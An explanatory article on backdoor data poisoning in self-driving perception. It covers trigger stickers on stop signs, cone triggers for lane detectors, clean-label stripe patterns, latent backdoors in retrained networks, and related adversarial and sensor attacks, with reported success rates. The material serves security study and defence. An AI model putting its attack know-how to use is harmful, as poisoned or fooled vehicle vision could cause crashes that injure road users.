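# Data poisoning with trigger patterns in the lane detection and traffic-sign recognition of self-driving cars

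## How a self-driving car learns to see, and how its training data can be poisoned

Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Self-driving cars are vulnerable to it because they learn to recognize stop signs and lane lines from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Companies gather road images, people and software label them, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. An attacker who changes the images or labels can therefore change what the network learns.

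One kind of poisoning teaches the model a backdoor, which is a hidden link between a trigger and a wrong output chosen by the attacker. The trigger can be a pattern, object or condition, such as a sticker on a sign or a traffic cone at the roadside. When no trigger is in view, a backdoored model works about as well as an unpoisoned one, so the poisoning stays hidden until the attacker uses it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with traffic signs.

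### From the camera to the wheel

Suppose a car's front camera photographs a road that curves right towards a stop sign. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical way of handling this scene, which uses a chain of separate modules. Perception finds the sign, the drivable road and the other vehicles, and estimates the vehicles' positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Meanwhile, a localisation layer works out where the car is on a map.

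The planner in such a chain receives only a list of objects and lines, not the camera image. If the list contains a speed-limit sign where a stop sign stands, the planner has no basis for braking at the sign unless a map or another sensor contradicts the camera.

Newer designs blur these boundaries. An end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration, and Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to this design in 2024. However, people now use the term loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, stresses that current end-to-end systems keep their internal structure but train the parts together to improve the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design of this kind. One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with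 laser pulses, to represent objects and road semantics. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, helps with rare scenes. A decoder then generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks them. A network must still interpret signs and lanes correctly in these designs.

### A box and a class, or a row of points

A sign recogniser is usually an object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in an image and names them. For a stop sign, it returns a rectangle, the class "stop" and a probability. In the detector that Gu and colleagues used, one network extracts visual features, another proposes regions that might contain a sign, and a third classifies each region as a type of sign or as "not a traffic sign".

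*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines a lane detector's output as a list of lane boundaries, each a set of points in the image, rather than a class. An attacker therefore poisons lane data by moving points, whereas with sign data the attacker can just change a sign's label.

Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, sort lane detectors into four families:

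- Segmentation models decide for every pixel whether it lies on a lane line, and a later step joins the chosen pixels into curves.
- Row-wise classification models go through the image row by row and pick the position in each row where a line most probably lies.
- Curve-fitting models output the parameters of a curve, such as a polynomial, which is cheap enough to run on a smartphone-like device but less accurate.
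- Anchor-based models start from preset straight lines and predict how far the real line departs sideways from them.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) lists a fifth family, which detects keypoints along the markings and clusters them into lines.

The car steers by these points. To test lane detectors in simulation, Sato and Chen connected them to the steering controller of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and used the middle between the left and right lines as the path to follow. An error of 60 centimetres in one line then moves the path by 30 centimetres, and the same error in both lines moves it by 60.

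### How labelled images become a model

Labelling is slow, and much of it is partly automated. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) describes how annotators approved each image, drew a box around every sign, and then gave each box a class. Software had already proposed boxes for them to start from, and at least two annotators saw each sign. For *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), a dataset of road users and their actions, a detector drew the boxes around traffic lights, and people filtered or adjusted them. Annotators named the type of each road user once, and the label was then copied to every frame in which that road user appeared. This saves a lot of labour, but a wrong first label is repeated in all of those frames.

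Dataset builders check their labels for errors. The ROAD-Waymo team wrote logical rules, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and sent violations back to the annotators for four rounds, until none remained. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) reports that 0.47% of the class labels in its Indian night-time dataset were wrong at the second check and none were wrong after the third. Such checks are meant to catch careless mistakes. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" would be caught by a person who looks at the picture but not by a rule about contradictions, because the label contradicts nothing else in the data.

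End-to-end systems need fewer hand-made labels because the network learns to predict how the human driver used the wheel and pedals. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how software then selects more fleet data for retraining, with a stage of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) on rare and dangerous situations. At Waymo, a model flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives as new training data and tests the result in simulation. Fewer people look at each example in such a loop, which leaves more of the checking to software.

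In training, software scales the images to a uniform size and feeds them to a network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function computes a penalty for each image, which is small when the output matches the label and large when it does not. The training procedure goes through the data many times, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the total penalty. Each full pass is called an epoch. Developers then measure accuracy on images they kept out of training.

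### Two tasks in one training run

Now let an attacker slip in some altered examples. Write x for an image and y for its label in the clean data, x′ and y′ for a poisoned image and its label, θ for the parameters, f for the network and L for the loss. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training objective as a sum of two parts:

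minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x′; θ), y′) over the poisoned examples

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) divides the training objective into a clean task and a backdoor task. The attacker doesn't need to touch the training software, because this is the same objective every developer uses. The division is only theoretical, since nothing in the data marks which examples belong to which task.

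Learning to read signs and learning to respond to the trigger do not conflict, because every poisoned picture contains the trigger, so the same picture never appears in both tasks with different labels. Gu and colleagues suggest imagining two networks side by side, one that reads signs and one that only looks for the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the sign reading when the trigger is present. An attacker who supplies only data cannot add a second network, but suitable weights inside a single network can do the same job. In their sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active if and only if the trigger was in the image.

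*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a version of this for simple classifiers. If we treat an image as a list of features, some of which are always zero in clean data, a trigger can switch on one of those unused features. Training can set that feature's weight freely without affecting clean images, because on those images the weight multiplies zero. Manoj and Blum describe the outcome as "learning two classifiers in one". Their argument needs spare capacity, and they show that some learning problems have none and cannot be backdoored. A vision network with millions of weights is unlikely to have this protection.

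A clean test set cannot reveal the backdoor because none of its images contain the trigger. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell, while the model gave triggered images the attacker's chosen label more than 99.9% of the time. Test images taken from the same poisoned collection would not reveal the backdoor either, because their wrong labels would match the model's wrong outputs, which would then count as correct. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that attacks that degrade a model on all inputs are easier to notice because they usually show up in standard performance metrics.

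Researchers describe a backdoor with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is how often the model gives the wrong output when the trigger is present, but its exact definition varies. Guo and colleagues compute it on triggered images from every class except the attacker's target class, since the model should assign images from that class to it anyway. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) uses a stricter definition, counting a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85. Lane detection has no target class, so researchers have to decide in each study how far a line must move for the attack to count as successful.

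In dirty-label poisoning, the altered examples have visibly wrong labels, while in clean-label poisoning, their labels look correct to a person who checks them.

### Ten stickers among a thousand stop signs

An invented example shows where the backdoor comes from. A training set holds 1,000 pictures of stop signs. An attacker puts a small sticker on ten of them and changes their label to "speed limit"; the other 990 stay as they were. The poisoning rate is 1%. (If the set also held 4,000 pictures of other signs, the rate would be 0.2%, with the same ten pictures doing the work.)

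A simplified network has just two weights. The weight b lowers the score for "speed limit" when a picture shows a stop sign, as all 1,000 pictures do, and the weight w raises it when the sign has the sticker. The score is therefore −b for a plain sign and w − b for a sign with the sticker. The standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into the probability of "speed limit". The loss on each picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to that picture's label.

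If w starts at zero, the sticker doesn't affect the score, so all 1,000 pictures get the same one. The best the model can do is assign each picture a 1% probability of "speed limit", because ten in a thousand have that label. The 990 clean pictures then contribute a total loss of about 10, while the ten poisoned ones contribute about 46, or four fifths of the loss. Changing b cannot reduce the total, because any reduction in loss on the ten poisoned pictures is outweighed by an increase on the other 990.

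Raising w lowers the loss on all ten poisoned pictures without affecting the clean ones, which have no sticker. With b at 5 and w at 10, the octagon and the word STOP add 5 points towards the right answer, but the sticker takes away 10, so the model calls a stop sign with the sticker a speed limit. Each of the 1,000 pictures now gets a probability of 99.3% for its assigned label, and the total loss drops from 56 to under 7. Doubling both weights brings it below 0.05. On 200 new stop signs, the model's clean accuracy is 100%. When the sticker is added to the same 200 signs, the model calls all of them speed limits, an attack success rate of 100%.

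The model learns to rely on the sticker, rather than the weather or the background, because only the sticker appears in all ten of those pictures and in none of the other 990. Rain and trees also appear among the 990, so relying on them would cause errors there. If 90 of the correctly labeled signs had carried the same sticker, only ten of the 100 signs with stickers would have been labeled "speed limit", and the model would have kept classifying such signs as "stop". A good trigger is therefore one that hardly ever appears in the clean data.

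The example makes the attack too easy in one respect, because a real network has no ready-made sticker feature. It has to build one from pixels, with the sticker at many sizes and angles, and ten pictures may well be too few for that. Still, attacks in experiments have not needed many poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks reached nearly 100% success at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about the share of labels that the Indian annotators had got wrong by accident before their last check. Some attacks needed only 50 or 100 examples. Manoj and Blum's proof also implies that the attacker needs a sufficient number of poisoned examples, which can be a tiny share of the whole. However, *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) finds that the share does matter in practice, along with the size of the trigger and the complexity of the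 model.

Networks often learn the trigger early as well. When Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than on clean ones in every case, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. They attributed this to the backdoor task being easier, because the network only has to learn a single fixed cue rather than everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog. However, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that networks can learn simple patches of the BadNets type, which are similar to stickers, more slowly than the clean data, though they learn them well in the end.

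Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training image with that feature changes the model's output on images that have it, and they expect a successful trigger to be among the strongest features. To show how ordinary a trigger can look, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The training objective alone does not distinguish a hat on a cat or a sticker on a stop sign from a legitimate clue such as the word STOP.

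## What separates a trigger backdoor from other ways of misleading a car's vision

Training treats a trigger like any other feature, so a definition of a backdoor has to draw on facts about the attacker as well as the network. A model has a trigger backdoor if three things are true:

1. Someone tampered with the model before deployment, through its training examples, its training procedure or its weights.
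2. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.
3. When the trigger is present, the model gives a wrong output that the attacker chose in advance.

Gu and colleagues define a backdoor formally. In their definition, P(x) = 1 if image x contains the trigger, and l(x) is the label the attacker wants. The tampered model must reach the accuracy its user requires on validation images. For every x with P(x) = 1, it must output l(x), and l(x) must differ from what an honestly trained model outputs on the same image. They also count attacks in which any wrong output will do, where the attacker still chooses in advance when the model fails but not how.

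To a driver, several other attacks look the same as a trigger backdoor. When a car runs a stop sign with a sticker on it, an attacker may have poisoned the car's network or computed a sticker that fools an unpoisoned one.

### Stickers, road patches and stripes

To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for an input that it gets wrong. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) did this with black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network gave the attacker's chosen label in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

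Researchers soon disputed whether such stickers threatened real cars. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on paper and photographed them. A detector found the signs altered by one method 45% as often as unaltered ones from half a metre, but 96% as often from a metre and a half. In a follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors on published pictures and videos of stickered signs, and both found them about as well as ordinary signs. They explain that the stickers had fooled a classifier, which received a small, neatly cropped picture of the sign, whereas a detector must locate the sign and places its box imprecisely, so the pattern's position in the box varies.

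They did not claim that detectors were immune. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a later attack, ShapeShifter, which altered stop signs so that one of those same detectors consistently mistook them for other objects under physical conditions. Still, the dispute points to an advantage of backdoors. An attacker who poisons the data can train the network on the trigger at many sizes and angles, whereas a sticker meant to fool a network trained on clean data has to exploit weaknesses that are already there.

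Lane detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a patch that looks like a stained road repair and makes the lane seem to bend. The car limits how fast its steering can change, so at 45 miles per hour one misread frame moves it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to fool the network on frame after frame while the camera's view shifts with the car, and Sato and colleagues simulated this drift when computing the patch. In 80 scenarios built from real driving records, the attack on OpenPilot succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and pushed the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds a typical driver needs to react.

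A more recent attack requires no elaborate pattern at all. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that stripes and checkerboards can mislead stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. For each pixel x in the left image, the software tries different shifts d and chooses the one with the lowest matching cost C(x, d). A larger shift means a nearer object. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains what happens when a pattern repeats every s pixels:

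C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

Several shifts then match about equally well, and the software may choose the wrong one. When the Florida team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger braking. The researchers found the weakness in every sensor, algorithm and AI model they tested. Simple repetition does not always work, though. In a *DepthVanish* test, a plain repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres.

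Stripes can satisfy two of the three conditions, since the system works normally without them and an attacker can choose whether an obstacle seems nearer or farther. They don't satisfy the third, because nobody has tampered with the model. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that the error can also happen without an attacker.

Retroreflective patches more closely resemble a trigger backdoor. Gupta and Passerone describe patches on traffic signs that are inconspicuous by day but cause misreadings at night, when a car's headlights strike them. Like a backdoor, the attack is dormant until something triggers it, but the dormant part is a patch on the sign, and the network itself has not been poisoned.

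### Tampered sensors

An attacker can also tamper with a car's camera before the car drives off, without changing the network. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a dotted sticker on the camera lens, so the attacker doesn't have to alter every sign. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on only one lens of a commercial stereo camera made the system report a surface about 2 metres ahead when the real one was 21 metres away.

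These attacks are why the definition specifies tampering with the model. Replacing the scratched lens removes the error, but a backdoor would survive the repair and be present in every other car that runs the same network.

Blinding and spoofing do not require access to the car. Parker (2026), in *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, reports a study in which heat sources made a thermal camera miss a pedestrian or show obstacles that did not exist. Gupta and Passerone describe "phantom" attacks, which use electronic displays to show a car fake pedestrians or speed limits. The network may be working correctly in that case, because the pedestrian on the display looks like a real one.

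### Poisoning that ruins accuracy

Some attacks tamper with training but leave no backdoor. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, added faint noise to training pictures of traffic signs and kept the correct labels. Each type of sign had its own noise pattern, computed to minimize the training loss. The network could then tell the signs apart by their noise without learning much about their shapes and symbols. On clean pictures, its accuracy fell from 99.90% to 10.6% for German signs and from 98.56% to 25.18% for Chinese signs.

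This is nearly the reverse of a backdoor, because the network works on pictures that contain the attacker's pattern and fails on ordinary ones. Any test with ordinary pictures would expose the failure.

The attack also requires poisoning nearly all of the training data. Hapuarachchi and colleagues reduced accuracy to 10.6% only by poisoning the whole training set, and accuracy stayed above 90% when they poisoned 95% of it. Backdoors have succeeded with only half a percent of the data poisoned. A backdoor can survive training on clean stop signs, but the network also learns from those signs what a stop sign looks like, which this attack is meant to prevent. Weaker noise, barely visible to people, reduced accuracy on the German signs only to 52.10%, and training on greyscale versions of the pictures restored it to 99.86%.

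NIST calls this kind of attack availability poisoning and distinguishes it from targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a few chosen inputs. A targeted attack might make a network misread one sign at one junction. The network would pass ordinary tests and give the wrong output the attacker chose, but it would have no trigger that the attacker could carry to another junction.

### Hard cases

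A network can acquire something very like a backdoor from data that no one has poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a network trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, classify the picture as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found small patches that work like planted triggers on ordinary networks, and concluded that backdoors are not tied to data poisoning.

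If somebody exploits such a shortcut, the result is an adversarial example under the definition used here, because nobody tampered with the training. The car makes the same mistake as it would with a backdoor, but the distinction matters to whoever has to fix the problem. A search for altered examples or a dishonest supplier will find nothing if every example is genuine. Investigators cannot tell the two flaws apart from the car's behaviour alone, because either can produce a wrong answer when a pattern is present.

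*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that works only for someone with a secret key, whereas anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness. The change to the input can also be much smaller. For an input with d dimensions, it is roughly d^ε for a small ε, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. If d is a million, √d is 1,000, while d^0.1 is about 4. A backdoor triggered by a sticker or a pair of traffic cones needs no secret key, so anyone who puts the right object in the right place will set it off.

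A backdoor can be activated by accident. Suppose an attacker has trained a lane detector to veer left at a certain splash of mud, and a passing lorry happens to leave a matching one. The mud would activate the backdoor even though nobody intended an attack that day. By definition, someone must have planted the link between trigger and response, but the trigger itself can come from anywhere. If matching mud were common, the car would veer so often that it no longer behaved normally, and testers would probably notice. Han and colleagues reduced this risk by using two cones close together near the lane boundary, one upright and one fallen. They found no such arrangement in the common traffic datasets they inspected.

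A sticker that fools a poisoned network may also fool a clean one, so the formal definition requires the output to differ from that of an honestly trained model. Suppose a sticker fools a poisoned network on 95 of 100 stop signs and an otherwise identical clean network on 30. The poisoning accounts for a difference of 65 signs, so an attack success rate of 95% overstates its effect. A good experiment therefore also tests the trigger on a clean model. When Han and colleagues did this, the cones caused average errors of 0.8 to 3.1 degrees in the clean models' predicted direction of travel, compared with 18.5 to 25.7 degrees in the poisoned models'. The cones alone cannot explain the larger errors.

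### What the attacker is able to change

NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Either can create a backdoor.

| Threat model | What the attacker can change | Data poisoning in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label poisoning | A share of the training images and their labels | Yes |
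| Clean-label poisoning | A share of the training images, with labels that still look correct | Yes |
| Full control of training | The data, the code and settings, and the finished weights | Only if the backdoor enters through the examples |
| Poisoned pre-trained model | A network that a developer downloads and retrains | Not of the developer's own data, though the network's maker may have poisoned the original data |

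Han and colleagues assume the attacker is a dishonest annotator or data vendor who can poison a small share of the examples but has no control over training. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, according to NIST, but rest on more realistic assumptions about the attacker.

Gu and colleagues assumed a much more powerful attacker, who trains the network for a customer and can change anything in the process. But they mainly used poisoned data, so their experiments are also relevant to attackers who control only the data, as long as the other training settings were ordinary. They also considered developers who download a backdoored network and retrain it, which may not remove the backdoor.

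An attacker with full control of training may not need to alter any training examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that a trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training, so checking the data would not reveal it. This works even if someone verifies that the training followed the prescribed procedure.

### Is a backdoor the more practical attack?

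Han and colleagues argue that adversarial examples may be impractical on real roads. To alter the camera's images digitally, an attacker needs access to the car's image processing while the car is driving. Physical adversarial patterns often look strange enough for people to notice, and a pattern that works on one road may fail on another. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger rather than relying on a pattern found by a search, so the trigger can be something as ordinary as traffic cones. The attacker in their study also doesn't need to know which type of lane detector the developer will train.

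The dirty road patch addresses some of these objections. In a user study, Sato and colleagues found it inconspicuous from the driver's view, and it also worked under different lighting and against different lane detectors. But their attacker needs full knowledge of the steering system, for example from reverse-engineering the same model of car, and has to record the target road in advance. The objection that such attacks transfer poorly from road to road is therefore still reasonable.

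Unlike an adversarial patch, a backdoor requires access to training data, which is its main disadvantage for an attacker. The attacker has to get the altered examples past the developer's checks, wait for the company to train and release the network, and then place the trigger where the right car will see it. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

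The difficulty of the first step depends on the developer. Han and colleagues note that companies commonly use outside annotation services, which would make it easier for a dishonest supplier. NIST adds that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. Neither point shows that an outsider could reach a manufacturer's private fleet data.

The road patch looks easier for an attacker who wants to push one car off the road at one known bend. A backdoor makes more sense for someone already inside the supply chain, who could use the same two cones as a trigger against any car with that network, on many different roads. The backdoor may also last longer. A software update can stop a patch computed for the old network from working, but poisoned examples that stay in the training data can plant the backdoor again in the new network.

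## Traffic signs misread when a trigger is present

Most later attacks on traffic-sign recognition are variations on a 2017 experiment. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 pictures of American roads in which every sign was already boxed and labeled. They sorted the signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on the pictures. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign.

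To poison a picture, the researchers pasted a trigger onto a stop sign and changed the label to "speed limit". They used the sign's bounding box to size the trigger, but the box did not show which way the sign was turned, so the trigger faced the camera squarely even when the sign did not.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
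| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs only | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |

A customer who compared only the averages would probably have accepted all three poisoned networks. But in the last row, where the bomb was the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, perhaps because all the mislabelled stop signs had been added to that class. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

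In a variant of the attack, Gu and colleagues gave signs with the yellow square a random wrong label instead of a chosen one. The poisoned network classified 1.3% of such signs correctly. A network trained without poisoned data classified 82.0% of them correctly, and 90.0% of signs without the square. The square alone therefore lowered accuracy by 8 points, and the poisoning lowered it by about another 81.

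All of these tests were digital. Gu and colleagues also tested the attack physically by sticking a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, so a trigger learned from pasted squares can evidently work on a real sign. But a single photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and the test didn't measure the effects of distance, angle or weather.

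### A backdoor that survives retraining

A company may download a trained network and adapt it to its own country's signs. Developers often do this by keeping the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retraining the remaining layers, because features learned on one country's signs are useful for another's. Gu and colleagues imitated this process with a network they had poisoned on American signs, keeping its convolutional layers and retraining the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes.

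On clean pictures, the Swedish network was right 74.9% of the time, slightly more often than one derived from an American network without a backdoor (72.7%). With the trigger on the signs, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other's fell only to 70.2%. The trigger alone therefore lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points, and the surviving backdoor lowers it by roughly 11 more.

The backdoor was weak in the retrained Swedish network. With the trigger present, the network still read three in five signs correctly, and its errors were not concentrated on any one wrong sign. The backdoor survived because the neurons that respond to the trigger are in the last convolutional layer, which retraining did not change. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons became active when the Swedish network processed a sign with the trigger.

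They then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of those neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. With a factor of 100, it fell to 30.8% and 59.4%. The 25% drop mentioned in their abstract matches the version with a factor of 20, not the plain retraining test. Editing weights is model poisoning, which a dishonest supplier of images cannot do.

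*Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that again lets the attacker choose the wrong answer. The attacker publishes a "teacher" network for others to adapt, for example one that recognises German signs and is likely to be retrained for American ones. The attacker trains the teacher so that a trigger produces nearly the same internal features as an American speed-limit sign, then removes that sign from the teacher's list of outputs. A user who tests the teacher for backdoors has little to find, because the teacher cannot give the wrong answer yet. When the user adds the American sign and retrains the last layers on clean data, these layers learn to attach the sign's label to its features, and therefore also to the trigger.

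The attack works only if the buyer leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The attacker must also control the teacher model's training, the same strong assumption that Gu and colleagues made.

### Correct labels and a faint wave

When an attacker supplies only data, anyone who checks the pictures can see the wrong labels. But Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) showed in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* that an attacker can plant a backdoor while leaving every label correct.

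They used small cropped pictures of 16 kinds of German sign, with about 1,000 training pictures of each. In one test, the attacker wanted other signs to be read as a 50 km/h limit. Barni and colleagues laid a faint wave over a fifth of the pictures of real 50 km/h signs and changed nothing else. At row i and column j of a picture m columns wide, the wave changes the brightness by

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

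where Δ is the strength of the wave and f is the number of cycles across the picture. The value does not depend on the row, so the wave looks like soft vertical stripes, which were almost but not quite invisible at the strength they used. A fifth of one class is about 200 pictures, or a little over 1% of the whole training set.

Clean-label poisoning is harder than dirty-label poisoning because the network can learn the correct labels without using the trigger. In the earlier example of ten mislabelled stop signs, only the sticker could explain the wrong labels, so the network had to use it. Here, each striped picture really does show a 50 km/h sign, and the network can classify it correctly from the number alone. The attacker must stripe enough pictures that the network learns to classify a sign as "50" from the stripes alone, rather than ignoring them. But if the attacker stripes too many,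 the network may come to depend on the stripes and miss ordinary 50 km/h signs.

On clean pictures, the poisoned network stayed above 95% accuracy for every kind of sign. With the stripes added, it misread many other signs as 50 km/h limits, though other speed limits were generally easier to convert than signs of a different design. The success rates that Barni and colleagues tabulate are averages over only the seven most easily attacked kinds of sign, so they overstate how well the attack would work on a sign picked at random. In many cases, the stripes also had to be considerably stronger in the test pictures than in the training pictures for the attack to work. In their experiment on handwritten digits, success depended heavily on the target digit. With a fifth of the target digit's pictures altered, the trigger turned 77% of other digits into a 2 but only 23% into a 4.

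The test was entirely digital. The stripes run across the whole image, including the background, but an attacker on a real road can change only the sign and not what is behind it.

### From image files to real signs

Pasting a trigger into an image file skips everything that happens between a real sticker and the network. Distance matters most. An object of width W at distance Z appears in the image with a width of

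w = F · W / Z

where F is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Suppose a phone films at 3,840 pixels across, with F at about 2,900. A Post-it note 7.6 centimetres wide is then 22 pixels wide from 10 metres away and fewer than 4 from 60 metres. If the software shrinks the frame to a third of its width before detection, the note measures 7 pixels at 10 metres and barely more than 1 at 60. At that size a flower and a yellow square are the same smudge.

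The viewing angle can make the trigger look compressed, and sun and shade change its colour. Jiang, Li and colleagues, who also attacked sign recognition, add that the image loses quality between the camera and the network. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) finds that earlier attacks on detectors neglected such factors and improved their results only in the digital world.

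In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested these attacks on 44 real-world videos with more than 32,000 frames. For the sign videos, a phone on the dashboard filmed real signs from 10 to 60 metres away while the car drove past at 30 to 80 km/h, in direct sun or shade. As triggers, they used Post-it notes at the top of the sign, at the bottom or outside it in some videos, and a flower sticker in others. They also filmed signs without a trigger and, in a separate set of videos, used a drone to film cars from above.

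Their main finding was that the usual method, pasting a digital trigger into training pictures, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it works on classifiers. The same contrast between classifiers and detectors appeared in the dispute over adversarial stickers. A detector has to recognize a sign from far away and close up, and the trigger's apparent size changes with distance, so the poisoned pictures need to show the sign and trigger at a range of distances.

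Doan and colleagues therefore designed their own attack, MORPHING, and report that it succeeded with real triggers, even when the poisoned pictures carried correct labels or an invisible version of the trigger. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using pictures of physical triggers from a prepared collection and inserting extra objects into empty parts of the training scenes. In Doan and colleagues' demonstration videos, the detector labels eight kinds of real sign, including stop and give-way signs, as a 110 km/h limit.

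#### A retest on the same signs

Dunnett and colleagues later trained four detectors on a public traffic-sign dataset and tested them on Doan and colleagues' real signs, with a blue square as the trigger. To make the detectors misread signs, they used ordinary dirty-label poisoning, pasting the square onto signs in the training images and changing those signs' labels. In a separate attack, meant to make the detectors miss signs entirely, they deleted the bounding boxes of signs with the square from the training labels.

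| Detector | Real signs given the attacker's class | Same signs for which the true class was also reported | Real signs that vanished (separate attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 79.8% | 22.2% | 70.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 21.8% | 35.5% |

The first column of results appears to refute Doan and colleagues. Pasted triggers transferred to real signs roughly 80% of the time or more, outperforming MORPHING (42% to 77%) on every detector.

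However, that column counts a sign as misread if any of the detector's boxes for it has the attacker's class. A detector can draw several boxes around one object, and the software that merges overlapping boxes usually merges only those of the same class, so a "stop" box and a "speed limit" box can both remain around one sign. Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's class for 94% of the signs and the true class for 99%, so it almost always reported both. Whether the car would then stop depends on how the rest of the system resolves the contradiction, which the success rate does not measure. On DINO and YOLOv5, the true class mostly disappeared, so there the attack did roughly what an attacker would want.

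This also casts some doubt on the earlier result from Gu and colleagues. They too used Faster R-CNN, and they did not report how many of their misread stop signs also kept a correct box. Their figure of more than 90% may include signs that the detector labelled both correctly and incorrectly.

Making real signs vanish was much harder. Some of the failures also occurred in digital tests, but on FCOS the success rate dropped from 59.0% with digitally pasted squares to 14.5% with real ones. A plausible reason is that an attacker needs only one confident wrong box to rename a sign, but has to suppress every correct box to hide it.

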